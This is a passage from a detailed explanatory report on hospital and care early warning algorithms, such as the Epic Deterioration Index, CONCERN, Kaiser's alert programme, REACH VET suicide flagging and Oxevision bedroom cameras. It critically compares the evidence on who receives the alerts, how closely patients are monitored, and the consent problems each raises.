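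An automated alert based on NEWS, used routinely at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, also failed to reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. The alert left ward nurses with alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop reacting to alerts that come too often.

More recent studies report better results. Their alerts went to different people, but the studies also differ in the score, the training and the comparison group.

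### The Epic Deterioration Index

Two of these studies used the Epic Deterioration Index, which the previous section compared with other scores. Gallo and colleagues describe it as an ordinal logistic regression, a formula that weights 31 items in the patient's record, adds them up and converts the total into a risk. The items include vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. The software recalculates the score, a number from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes.

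The index's structure is closer to NEWS than the label "AI" suggests, but *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic has not published the details of its formula or training. Published accounts also differ on what the index is meant to predict. Gallo and colleagues list rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care, cardiac arrests and deaths, while *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* lists death, transfer and resuscitation. If rapid response calls are included, the index partly predicts which patients staff will worry about.

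Hundreds of hospitals have adopted the index since its release in 2017. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* reports that the best cut-off for action remains unclear, and that Epic does not publish the index's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. Each hospital therefore has to find its own cut-off. Stanford Hospital in California tested how well the index predicted events 6 to 18 hours ahead in 6,232 of its patients, and chose a cut-off of 65. At that cut-off, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value were both about 20%. Roughly four in five alerts would be false, and ward staff would still have to find about 80% of deteriorations without an alert.

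### Straight to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends the index's most serious warnings directly to its rapid response teams. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes three bands: green below 30, yellow from 30 to 59, and red from 60. When a patient enters the red band, the system notifies the on-duty team through their mobile devices. It sends no notification if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. The ward nurse does not have to decide whether the patient is ill enough to call the team, or persuade anyone to come.

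Nahass and colleagues evaluated the system in a 2026 *NEJM AI* paper covering 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced, and that the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for patients' risk. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

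Even with direct notification, more than 60% of high-risk stays had no recorded call-out. The suppression rules explain some of these. In other cases, the team may have looked at the record and decided not to go. When the alert goes straight to the team, someone still has to decide whether a visit is needed, but the team makes that decision instead of the ward.

The study's main weakness, shared by most of the NEWS studies in the first section, is that it compares patients before and after the change. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that other events at the same time can strongly distort such comparisons. Adjusting for risk removes some of this distortion, but it can only correct for differences that the records contain. The fall from 23.1% to 18.6% is a 24% reduction in the odds of death before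 adjustment and an 18% reduction after it, which suggests that the later patients were less ill to begin with.

The alerts may also have changed who counted as high-risk. The index relies on what staff enter, and RWJBarnabas trained its clinicians as part of the programme. If they began to measure and record more, some patients who would previously have stayed in the yellow band could have reached the red one. These patients would probably be less ill than the others in the red band, so the death rate there would fall even if nobody's outcome had changed.

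Patients who scored just below the red band can help test whether the notifications reduced deaths, because their scores did not trigger a notification to the team. If their death rate fell as much as the red band's, something other than the notifications probably explains both falls. A general improvement in care would be a less likely explanation if their death rate stayed level, although staff training could still have affected both groups. Rutgers Health and Pennic give death rates only for the high-risk group, so a general improvement in care remains a possible explanation.

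The size of the effect is another reason for caution about its cause. An 18% reduction in odds would lower deaths from 23.1% to about 19.8%, a fall of 3.3 percentage points, while call-outs rose by 12.2 points. If the extra call-outs explained the whole effect, the teams would have prevented one death for about every four of them, a remarkable success rate for patients whom staff would previously have left to ward care. Part of the benefit could have come from earlier visits to patients who would have had a call-out anyway. The rest may have come from other parts of the programme or from unrelated changes.

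The researchers who ran the programme attribute the result to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and notifications to the team, rather than to the score alone. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, told Rutgers Health that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". Pennic presents the study as proof that the score and the notifications together reduced mortality. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes only an association, which fits the study's design better.

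### To the nurse and the doctor together

Stanford sent its alerts to the patient's own nurse and physician at the same time because of how they work. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the plan for the Stanford programme, describes nurses who spend most of the day on one unit and physicians who move between several, with an average of 12 patients per team and a maximum of 20. If only the nurse had been alerted, they would still have had to find the physician, while a physician alerted alone might have been several floors away.

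When a patient's score reached 65, both received a message asking them to meet briefly and work through a checklist of possible reasons for decline. They also had to consider preventive action and plan what to do if the patient got worse. The hospital did not require any particular treatment or a call to the rapid response team.

Gallo and colleagues studied 9,938 patients in four general medical units from January 2021 to November 2022. They had no randomised control group, so they used regression discontinuity, which relies on patients just above and just below a cut-off being very similar. A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is almost as ill as one whose score peaks at 65.1, and a single pulse reading could account for the difference, but only the second patient's nurse and doctor get an alert. For patients very close to the cut-off, chance therefore largely determines whether their nurse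 and doctor are alerted.

The researchers plotted how often patients had a bad event against their highest score, and fitted one line to patients who scored below 65 and another to those who scored above it. Risk rises gradually with the score, so the two lines should meet at 65 if the alert had no effect. A gap between them at that point estimates the alert's effect. The calculation used 963 patients who scored within seven points of the cut-off.

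At the cut-off score of 65, the rate of escalations (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) dropped by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true reduction could be large or close to nothing. When the researchers included patients more than nine points from the cut-off, the interval included zero.

The researchers found that patients on either side of the cut-off were of similar age and had similar long-term illnesses, and they saw no sign of scores bunching on one side. They then ran the same analysis on patients whose scores the computer had calculated but not shown to staff. That group had no significant gap at 65, as one would expect if the alert had caused the original gap. These checks make the Stanford result better evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after comparison, at least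 for patients near the cut-off. The result reveals little about patients with scores further away, such as 45 or 85, and it comes from one academic hospital.

The outcome is harder to interpret than the method because two of its three parts, rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care, are decisions by staff. Fewer calls could mean that early treatment kept patients well, or that a nurse and doctor who had just met about a patient felt less need for outside help, whether or not they were right. RWJBarnabas reported a rise in calls as part of its success, while Stanford counted a fall towards success. Each interpretation is plausible for its own programme, but a change in the number of calls does not by itself show that patients were better off.

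The effect on deaths would be decisive, but the Stanford study was too small to measure it well. Deaths fell by an estimated 0.4 percentage points at the cut-off, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6. Transfers to intensive care fell by an estimated 7.5 points and calls or arrests by 4.1, but neither result was statistically significant on its own.

### Shown to the whole team, without a command

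The CONCERN score (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses), developed by a team led from Columbia University, uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to predict deterioration over the next 24 hours. It does not tell staff what to do. Nurses often notice small changes, such as paler skin or slightly odd behaviour, before vital signs become clearly abnormal. They then tend to check the patient more often and write more than the hospital requires. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the model uses the frequency and timing of these assessments.

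The invented patient with a chest infection in the first section had a NEWS2 of 4 at 2 pm, which allowed up to six hours until her next check. If her nurse is uneasy and looks in every hour, the extra visits don't affect her NEWS2 unless a measurement changes, but CONCERN can count the visits themselves as a sign of risk.

Dependence on staff suspicion weakened Epic's early sepsis model, but CONCERN uses that suspicion deliberately. A CONCERN warning may add little for a nurse who is already worried, but it can alert a doctor who has not read her notes or seen how often she has been at the bedside.

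Every nurse and prescriber caring for the patient sees a green, yellow or red icon on the main patient list, which the software updates hourly. The icon does not interrupt their work, and they can open another screen that explains the prediction. Existing escalation rules stay the same, so a red icon creates no new duty to act.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024, preprint) tested the score in 74 units at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in April 2025. A computer randomly assigned 37 units to show the icon and 37 to continue as usual. The trial ran for one year at each of two health systems, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays in total.

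In the units with the icon, 181 patients died, compared with 265 in the other units. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given moment was 35.6% lower (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Sepsis was 7.5% less likely, but unexpected transfers to intensive care were about 25% more likely. Rates of cardiac arrest and readmission did not differ significantly. Stays were about 15 hours shorter on average. The preprint reports this as a reduction of 11.2%, but the averages it gives, 157.9 and 172.7 hours, differ by about 9%.

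This result is striking because the icon does not require anyone to act. It is much harder to attribute to a general improvement in care, because the units were randomly assigned and both kinds operated at the same time in the same hospitals. The increase in transfers is consistent with doctors moving patients to intensive care earlier and saving some of them. Rossetti and colleagues favour that explanation, but the trial did not test it separately.

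The trial counted only each patient's first bad event, so a patient who had an unexpected transfer to intensive care and later died there counted as a transfer. The icon units had more transfers, which could have left some of their deaths uncounted. A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole difference in deaths. At the usual-care rates, the icon group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers, but it had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, they would account for fewer than half of the 133 fewer deaths. Deaths after sepsis would also go uncounted if sepsis was the first event, but this would tend to affect the usual-care group more, because fewer patients in the icon group had sepsis first.

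The exclusions raise another doubt. The researchers left out patients in palliative care and those with an order against resuscitation or intubation, if the order came before any of the trial's outcomes. Doctors may write such orders after a patient has entered a study unit. If red icons led doctors to discuss resuscitation earlier, more dying patients in the icon group would have been excluded. This is only a possibility, but comparing all deaths, including those of excluded patients, would test it.

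*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial's earlier protocol, described a phased introduction of the score. Rossetti and colleagues switched to random assignment of units before the trial began, which made the design stronger. They later analyzed patients rather than units because patients often changed units, and attributed each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. They had trained the model at one of the two health systems and tested it at the other. Hospitals where nurses chart differently may therefore see weaker results, especially if they automate measurements that nurses now choose to take.

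### To nurses who check the alert first

Kaiser Permanente, an American insurer and hospital group, sends alerts first to specially assigned nurses who work away from the ward. In its Advance Alert Monitor programme, these nurses review the records of patients the model has flagged and then contact the rapid response team at the patient's hospital. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated the programme as it spread through 19 hospitals from August 2016 to February 2019.

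Among 548,838 hospital stays outside intensive care, 43,949 (about 8%) reached the alert threshold. That is two to three patients a day at each hospital, which a small group of remote nurses could plausibly review. Because the hospitals started the programme at different times, Escobar and colleagues could compare 15,487 stays where an alert led to a response with 28,462 that reached the same threshold when the system was not running. Deaths within 30 days of reaching the threshold were 16% lower with the programme (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

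The comparison is stronger than a simple before-and-after study because some hospitals were using the system while others were still waiting to start. But hospitals that started later contributed more of the patients not covered by the programme, and hospitals may differ in ways that the adjustment missed. The share of patients covered also grew over time, so any general fall in deaths would make the programme look more effective. Gallo and colleagues class the study's design as vulnerable to bias.

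When most alerts are false, remote review can spare the team unnecessary visits. A nurse can dismiss an alert that comes from a recording error or concerns a problem the doctors are already treating. But the review takes time, and the remote nurse can see only what is in the record. Someone in the room might more easily notice that a patient looks much worse than the recorded numbers would suggest. The study can't show whether the review did more good than harm, because it had no comparison group whose alerts went directly to the team.

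Duke now uses a version of this approach with nurses who can go to the bedside. Its new machine-learning model has run at Duke University Hospital since May 2025 and checks patients in intermediate care every 20 minutes. An alert goes to the charge nurse of the hospital's response team. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, a nurse who does rounds across the hospital reads the record and briefly assesses the patient. If the patient is getting worse, this nurse calls a rapid response and meets with the attending physician. If there is only a concern, the nurse tells the doctor on call and the patient's own nurse, and keeps the patient on the rounding list for a day.

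By mid-April 2026, the software had sent 3,966 alerts for 1,437 stays at Duke University Hospital, almost three for each stay. The response team's nurses helped lengthen the pause after each alert from four hours to six. At a third hospital, Duke Regional, DIHI planned to set the cut-offs based on the model's performance and how many patients the nurses could see. Duke is still studying the effect on patients, so its experience is more useful for learning how to make the workload bearable than for judging whether the alerts save lives.

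### Does the recipient matter more than the model?

The four main evaluations differ in what they asked of staff and in how well they can show an effect on deaths.

| Evaluation | Who received the warning | What the recipient had to do | Compared with | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWJBarnabas (Rutgers Health) | Rapid response team | Consider an assessment | Earlier patients | Odds 18% lower |
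| Stanford (Gallo and colleagues) | Patient's nurse and physician | Meet and use a checklist | Patients just under the cut-off | No significant change |
| CONCERN (Rossetti and colleagues) | All of the patient's nurses and prescribers | Nothing new | Randomly assigned units without the icon | Risk 36% lower |
| Kaiser (Escobar and colleagues) | Remote nurse, then rapid response team | Review the record and contact the team | Hospitals still waiting to start | Risk 16% lower within 30 days |

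The Epic index did no better than NEWS in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, so it is hard to attribute the results at RWJBarnabas and Stanford to an exceptionally accurate model. If the index did help patients there, the response to its warnings probably mattered more than its accuracy relative to other scores.

A large Danish study also suggests that better prediction may add little on its own. It appeared first as the preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* and then in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and Yesil (2026) summarised it in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*. The study compared how well NEWS and a complex machine-learning model, which also used laboratory results and medical history, predicted death within 24 hours across about two million admissions at 15 hospitals. The complex model had a better AUROC in the preprint (0.932 against 0.902), but its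 advantage in net benefit was at most 1.9 more correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients in the final figures.

For patients with a NEWS below 5, the gain was 0.9 per 10,000. For those with a NEWS of 7 or more, it was 78.1 per 10,000, or about one in every 128 patients. The study could not establish the claim in Yesil's headline that AI scores help only high-risk patients, because it used old records to compare one score with another, and nobody received an alert. A small advantage over NEWS in low-risk patients also does not mean that monitoring them has no value, since NEWS itself may be useful.

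The patients who gained most from the complex model already have scores that should trigger an emergency assessment under the NEWS2 rules. A more accurate model might help a busy team decide which of them to see first, but it would seldom be the reason the team was first called. A hospital that responds poorly to a NEWS of 7 would probably do better to improve its response before buying a new model.

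However, not all the evidence suggests that results differ because of who receives the alert. In Kollef's trial, alerts went to a rapid response team but did not lower mortality. CONCERN required less of staff than any of the other programmes, yet its trial reported the largest relative fall in deaths. This may be because it provides different information, and provides it earlier. Rossetti and colleagues cite their own previous work, in which CONCERN predicted deterioration up to 42 hours before other scores. If that advantage holds elsewhere, the choice of data could matter more than the formula or the person who receives the alert.

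Who should be told may also depend on how much warning the score gives. In the Yale study, the Epic index gave a median of only one hour's warning at the higher cut-off. Edelson and colleagues cite research suggesting that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration. If a nurse has to find a doctor, who then has to call the critical care team, that could take up most of the hour, so it makes sense for such a score to alert the team directly. With a day's warning, the patient's own nurse and doctor have time to order tests, change the treatment and watch the result, and sending the team immediately could waste its time. No trial described here tested this idea.

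Some researchers doubt that hospitals need a combined score. In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues argue for simple criteria with a low threshold for calling help, in a hospital where staff feel responsible for acting on them. They conclude that such a system is likely to work better than adding up points in the electronic record. It would produce more calls, so the hospital would need a team large enough to answer them.

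The RWJBarnabas and Stanford studies come closest to comparing recipients, because they used the same index with similar cut-offs. Their results do not show that a direct call to the rapid response team (RWJBarnabas) prevents more deaths than a meeting between nurse and doctor (Stanford). The adjusted fall in deaths at RWJBarnabas was about 3.3 percentage points, and Stanford's confidence interval included falls of up to 6.4, so the Stanford programme could have had the same effect on mortality without the study detecting it.

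Each programme combined a score, a cut-off, a recipient, instructions and often training, and each study compared the whole package with ordinary care. Even a well-randomised trial of such a package can't show which part caused any effect. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in four New York hospital units. The study had a useful control group, for whom the software generated alerts but did not send them. In the other group, alerts went either to the patient's nurses and physicians or to a team of intensive care physicians. The study was not randomised, and it compared sending alerts with not sending them, rather than comparing recipients. To find out who should be told, a hospital would have to keep the score and cut-off the same and randomly assign wards to send alerts to different recipients, with enough patients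 to measure deaths as well as call-outs.

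## How do scores decide how closely a person is watched?

An early warning score also determines how often staff check a patient. Under NEWS2, this ranges from every 12 hours to continuously. Closer monitoring can catch danger sooner, but it wakes patients, takes staff away from other people and can feel intrusive. Areia, King and colleagues interviewed 15 patients and 15 nurses on a British surgical ward for *Experiences of current vital signs monitoring practices and views of wearable monitoring* (2021). Both groups thought continuous monitoring could improve safety, but they described noise, discomfort and difficulty moving about. Most said wearable monitors should not replace contact with nurses.

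Too little monitoring is the harder mistake to notice, because the skipped check is often the one that would have revealed the problem.

### Fewer checks at night

Hospital patients rarely get a full night's sleep. *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep* cites a neurology study in which staff interrupted patients on 92% of more than 3,300 patient nights. The longest stretch without an interruption averaged about four hours.

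At the University of California, San Francisco, Najafi and colleagues (2022) tested whether an algorithm could help doctors safely cancel some overnight vital sign checks. It used data from the patient's record to estimate how likely their vital signs were to stay within the normal range overnight. When the estimate was high enough, the patient's doctor got a notification and could cancel the night's checks, dismiss the message for an hour or dismiss it for the day. The algorithm could not cancel checks itself. The doctor made that decision, although nurses do the checks and patients are woken by them.

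The team set the cut-off at a 90% predicted chance of normal vital signs. ACSH's *To Sleep, Perchance to Dream*, an article from an American science advocacy group, quotes the team as saying they chose it to balance safety against the number of patients who could benefit. At that cut-off, 94% of the nights the algorithm marked as safe were normal. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the algorithm correctly predicted 84% of normal nights but only 70% of abnormal ones. Because most nights are normal, an algorithm can miss nearly a third of the abnormal ones and still be right about most of the nights it marks as safe.

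The trial covered 1,930 hospital stays in 2019 and randomly assigned about half of them to the notification.

| Outcome | With the notification | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of night-time checks | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| Stays with delirium | 108 (11%) | 123 (13%) |
| Transfers to intensive care | 49 (5%) | 47 (5%) |
| Emergency "code blue" calls | 2 (0.2%) | 9 (0.9%) |

Checks fell by about 31%. The trial was designed mainly to reduce delirium (acute confusion), but the small difference in delirium could easily be due to chance. The difference in code blue calls, which hospitals use for emergencies such as cardiac arrest, was also not statistically significant.

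The results on safety are reassuring but do not rule out some harm. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in the rate of transfers to intensive care runs from 1.7 percentage points lower to 2.1 points higher. The upper end would be a relative increase of about two-fifths.

The gain in sleep was also small. According to Scaletta, a hospital doctor who summarised the trial, patients had an average of 4.95 hours of opportunity for sleep with the notification and 4.57 without it, a difference of 23 minutes. In the neurology study, patients lost the most sleep to neurological checks and tests elsewhere in the hospital, which an algorithm for vital signs would not prevent. Ko (2022), in *Using a Real-Time Prediction Algorithm to Improve Sleep in the Hospital*, adds that delirium has many causes besides poor sleep, and that the patients had an average age of only 53. Older patients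 are at greater risk of delirium, so they might benefit more, but they might also be less safe without checks.

### Extra attention for veterans at risk of suicide

In 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began REACH VET, a programme that uses a score to give some patients more attention than they would otherwise get. The VA started it partly because asking patients about suicidal thoughts misses many of those in danger. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by McCarthy, one of the programme's researchers, reports that 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative on a standard question.

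Every month, software scores the suicide risk of everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years and flags the 0.1% with the highest scores at each facility. The original model used 61 variables, including diagnoses, medication, past suicide attempts and use of care. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports about 6,800 flagged patients a month in 2021. Because the cut-off is local, a veteran at a facility with many high-risk patients could go unflagged with a score high enough to be flagged elsewhere.

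When a veteran is flagged, a coordinator at the facility finds the right clinician, who reviews the veteran's care, considers changes and contacts them. The changes, which the flag does not make by itself, can include more frequent contact or a safety plan setting out what the person will do in a crisis. According to Nextgov's *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025), the help is meant to be voluntary. The clinician can therefore decide whether to offer closer attention. The veteran can decline it, but the scoring covers everyone in VA care.

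The flag is a weak predictor of suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found a positive predictive value of 0.05%, or one suicide for every 2,000 flags. At that rate, three or four of the 6,800 patients flagged in a month would die by suicide. The model missed 98.1% of suicides, so the absence of a flag does not show that a veteran is safe. The model did better, though still poorly, at predicting suicides and suicide attempts combined.

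Much of the difficulty comes from how rare suicide is. Even among people at many times the average risk, very few die in any one month. The response therefore also has to be worthwhile for the 1,999 in 2,000 who would not die that month. A review of treatment and a friendly phone call might meet that standard, but an unwanted hospital admission would not.

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the programme helps by comparing 173,313 people before and after it began. People tend to enter the top 0.1% at a particularly bad time and often improve afterwards without extra help, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The researchers therefore made three comparisons, shown here for the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt.

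| Change from the 6 months before a patient qualified to the 6 months after | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme (2014–2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme (2017–2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Documented attempts fell by 10 percentage points among flagged patients, but most of that fall would probably have happened anyway. The programme might explain the 2-point difference between the two rows. After adjustment for age and sex, the estimate rose to 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). Adjusting for only two characteristics more than doubled the estimate, which is a reason to be cautious about its size. Closer attention could also have led staff to record more attempts, in which case the true fall would be larger.

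Flagged patients also kept slightly more appointments, had fewer mental health admissions, and were about 8 percentage points more likely to get a new safety plan. The programme's effect may have been weaker early on, because clinicians reviewed the care of only 46% of flagged patients in March 2017, compared with 99% by September 2021.

McCarthy and colleagues found no significant effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, re-examined this with more patients and a longer follow-up. At 24 months, the hazard ratio for suicide was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24), which is consistent with anything from a cut of about a third to an increase of about a quarter. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would require about 1.4 million patients, and they had 266,246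 observations. The studies are too small to rule out that the programme saves lives, but after several years the VA has no direct evidence that it does.

### Which veterans get the extra attention

A 2024 investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organisation that covers women, criticised the model's choice of variables. It found that the model gave priority to White men and ignored sexual violence, according to The Markup's *VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help* (2024). VA officials had considered including military sexual trauma but decided against it. Disabled American Veterans, a charity, also criticised the model for using men as its baseline (GovExec, 2024). One in three women veterans has told a VA clinician about military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men.

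The outcome the model is trained to predict may explain part of the problem. Dent and colleagues note that people who die by suicide are more often male than people who survive an attempt. A model trained on deaths will therefore tend to rank men higher, while one trained on attempts might select more women. The VA has to decide which outcome matters more to the programme.

The VA introduced a revised model in June 2025. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the new version adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, and no longer uses race or ethnicity. As long as the programme takes the top 0.1%, each veteran brought in by the new variables will displace someone else. Both evaluations used data from before the revision, so they don't show whether the new selection leads to better results.

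### Alerts that interrupt and alerts that wait

A score can only increase attention to a patient if someone notices it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of two ways to show clinicians the same warning. The trial took place at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, in neurology clinics that did not routinely ask every patient about suicide.

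When a patient checked in, a model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The estimate was 2% or more at 596 of 7,732 visits, and the computer randomly assigned these visits to one of two displays. In one group, a window opened and prompted the clinician to make a decision about screening. In the other, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician had to move the cursor over them to open the same window.

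| | Window opened by itself | Note in the side panel |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The model and the clinics were the same, so the display caused the difference in decisions. Whoever chooses between a window and a side panel therefore strongly influences which patients get asked about suicide. Walsh and colleagues, who designed both displays with neurologists from the clinics, note that clinicians generally prefer displays that don't interrupt them, even knowing they may overlook them.

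Clinicians in the interrupted group documented an assessment after only about half of their decisions to screen. Some may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, and others may have clicked to close the window and then run out of time. The documented rate of 22% is therefore the safer measure of the window's effect. A year earlier, when the same clinics had neither display, clinicians documented an assessment at 8% of comparable visits, so the side panel did no better than having no alert.

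Clinicians may still respond to passive displays. The CONCERN icon did not interrupt anyone either, yet its trial reported fewer deaths. Hospital staff have many chances to notice an icon because they look at their patient list throughout a shift, while a neurologist may have only one short visit.

The trial did not show that more screening prevents suicide, and its results raise doubts about the model's predictions. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so about 19 suicide attempts would be expected among the 561 patients within 30 days, but the researchers found none in either group. Screening cannot explain this, because clinicians rarely decided to screen patients in the side-panel group. Vanderbilt may have missed attempts treated at other hospitals, but the model may also greatly overestimate the risk for neurology patients.

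More interruptions also mean more work. As with sepsis alerts, the amount depends on the cut-off and how repeat alerts are handled. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* adds that it depends on how many of the patients clinicians already know to be at risk. At Vanderbilt, the alert concerned only 8% of visits, which may be one reason clinicians tolerated it. They could dismiss the alert without screening the patient. The ethics board let the researchers run the trial without patients' consent, partly because asking for consent could itself have prompted a conversation about suicide.

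### Sensors at home

People at home usually have no nurse nearby to respond to an alert. In *New and emerging technology for adult social care*, Glasby, Litchfield and colleagues (2022) studied a system of home sensors with AI at three sites in England. They gave the product an invented name, IndependencePlus. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public body, funded the work.

Those involved hoped that the sensors would detect changes in people's needs early, help people to live independently and save money. They also expected the system to reassure people who receive care and the relatives and friends who look after them. But the sensors could not collect the data needed for these benefits, and staff found the system complicated. The sites had no systematic process for deciding whether to adopt AI.

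Glasby and colleagues also found that such a system requires changes to funding, training and the way care is organised, and that services struggling with immediate crises had little capacity for prevention. A sensor might show that a woman is getting up more often at night, but this helps only if a care worker has time to visit and ask why. The researchers had trouble recruiting people who receive care and their carers, so the study is better evidence about the organisations than about how people experience monitoring at home.

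Care organisations had the main say in whether to introduce the sensors and whether to stop using them. Seeking informed consent was part of introducing them. A person may find it difficult to consent freely if they fear that refusing a sensor will mean less help, or if a worried relative wants it more than they do.

### Cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

Camera-based monitoring has caused a much sharper dispute. The best-known system in England is Oxevision, which uses an infrared camera in a patient's bedroom to detect movement and measure pulse and breathing. Its maker, Oxehealth, renamed itself LIO in 2025. Between 40% and half of England's mental health trusts, which run NHS psychiatric hospitals, reportedly use Oxevision. Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny* describes a staff screen that shows each bed in green, yellow or red depending on the alert.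 Staff can select a patient and see video for 15 seconds while the system takes readings.

Cameras appeal partly because they address the problem that the San Francisco trial tried to solve. They can check a sleeping patient's breathing without anyone opening the door. But a camera is also intrusive, and some patients find it worse than having someone come in. A woman who worked in mental health care and later became a patient told Channel 4 News that staff monitored her with Oxevision after she had refused. She dragged her mattress into the shower room because it was the only place without a camera.

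The evidence of benefit is disputed. LIO told Williamson (2026), in *'Creepy' Bedroom Surveillance Tech a 'Clear Legal Risk' for NHS Trusts*, that the system had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 self-harm incidents on the wards of one Essex trust. These counts do not show how many of the incidents staff would have discovered anyway. A review commissioned by NHS England found that the evidence does not support using surveillance technology on mental health wards to improve safety or care, or to reduce costs.

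Bereaved families argue that cameras can make patients less safe because staff rely on them instead of checking in person. Elise Sebastian, 16, died on a ward in Essex in 2021. Staff had not checked on her adequately and had muted her Oxevision monitor. Her death shows that a bedroom camera cannot protect a patient if nobody responds, though it does not establish that the system causes harm overall. In Channel 4 News' *The mental health patients being monitored by controversial camera system*, Priya Singh, a solicitor for some of the families, says that seeing a patient move is not enough and that someone has to go in and ask whether they are all right.

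In *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* (February 2025), NHS England says staff should always seek consent from patients who have the capacity to give it, and the care plan should explain how to withdraw it. If a patient lacks capacity, staff need consent from someone with legal authority or, if there is no such person, must follow a formal process to decide what is in the patient's best interests. Hospitals must never use the technology on everyone in a ward by default, or to make up for low staffing. Under these principles, each trust decides whether to buy and use cameras. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, calls the principles a weak appeal that does not oblige trusts to comply.

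The right to refuse is less clear for patients detained under the Mental Health Act. Under CQC's *Brief guide* (2025), inspectors should look for consent or a best-interests assessment for other patients. For detained patients, the guide refers instead to the Act's code of practice and to "considering patients' views", which a hospital can do and still leave the camera on. Under NHS England's principles, staff should seek consent, with no distinction between detained patients and others.

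A patient's written right to refuse also depends on staff turning the camera off. In April 2026, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS, partly upheld a complaint by a patient known as Miss B. Williamson reports that the Essex trust had not sought her consent, given her enough information or turned the camera off when she asked. The ombudsman told the trust to pay her £925. The trust apologised and said it was changing its consent policies. LIO says it supports explicit consent, but that hospitals and clinicians are best placed to decide how to use the technology.

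Some critics think better consent procedures would not be enough. Rachel Harger, a solicitor for the campaign group Stop Oxevision, argues that patients can only give meaningful consent to something that has a clear clinical reason. At the public inquiry into deaths under mental health services in Essex, lawyers for bereaved families have called for an end to the use of Oxevision on psychiatric wards. UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*, relaying a Guardian report, adds that LIO's head of patient safety told the inquiry that the evidence does not prove the system ineffective or unsafe. The inquiry's chair, Kate Lampard, can make interim recommendations. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (early October 2026) reports that she would do so if she found issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety".

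## How do scores decide who is seen first?

When people are ranked, one person can move up only if somebody else moves down. This is true of the queue in an emergency department, a care programme with a fixed number of places, the queue for home care in Australia (covered in the next section) and the waiting list for donated organs. By contrast, a false alert about one patient wastes staff time but does not change anyone else's score.

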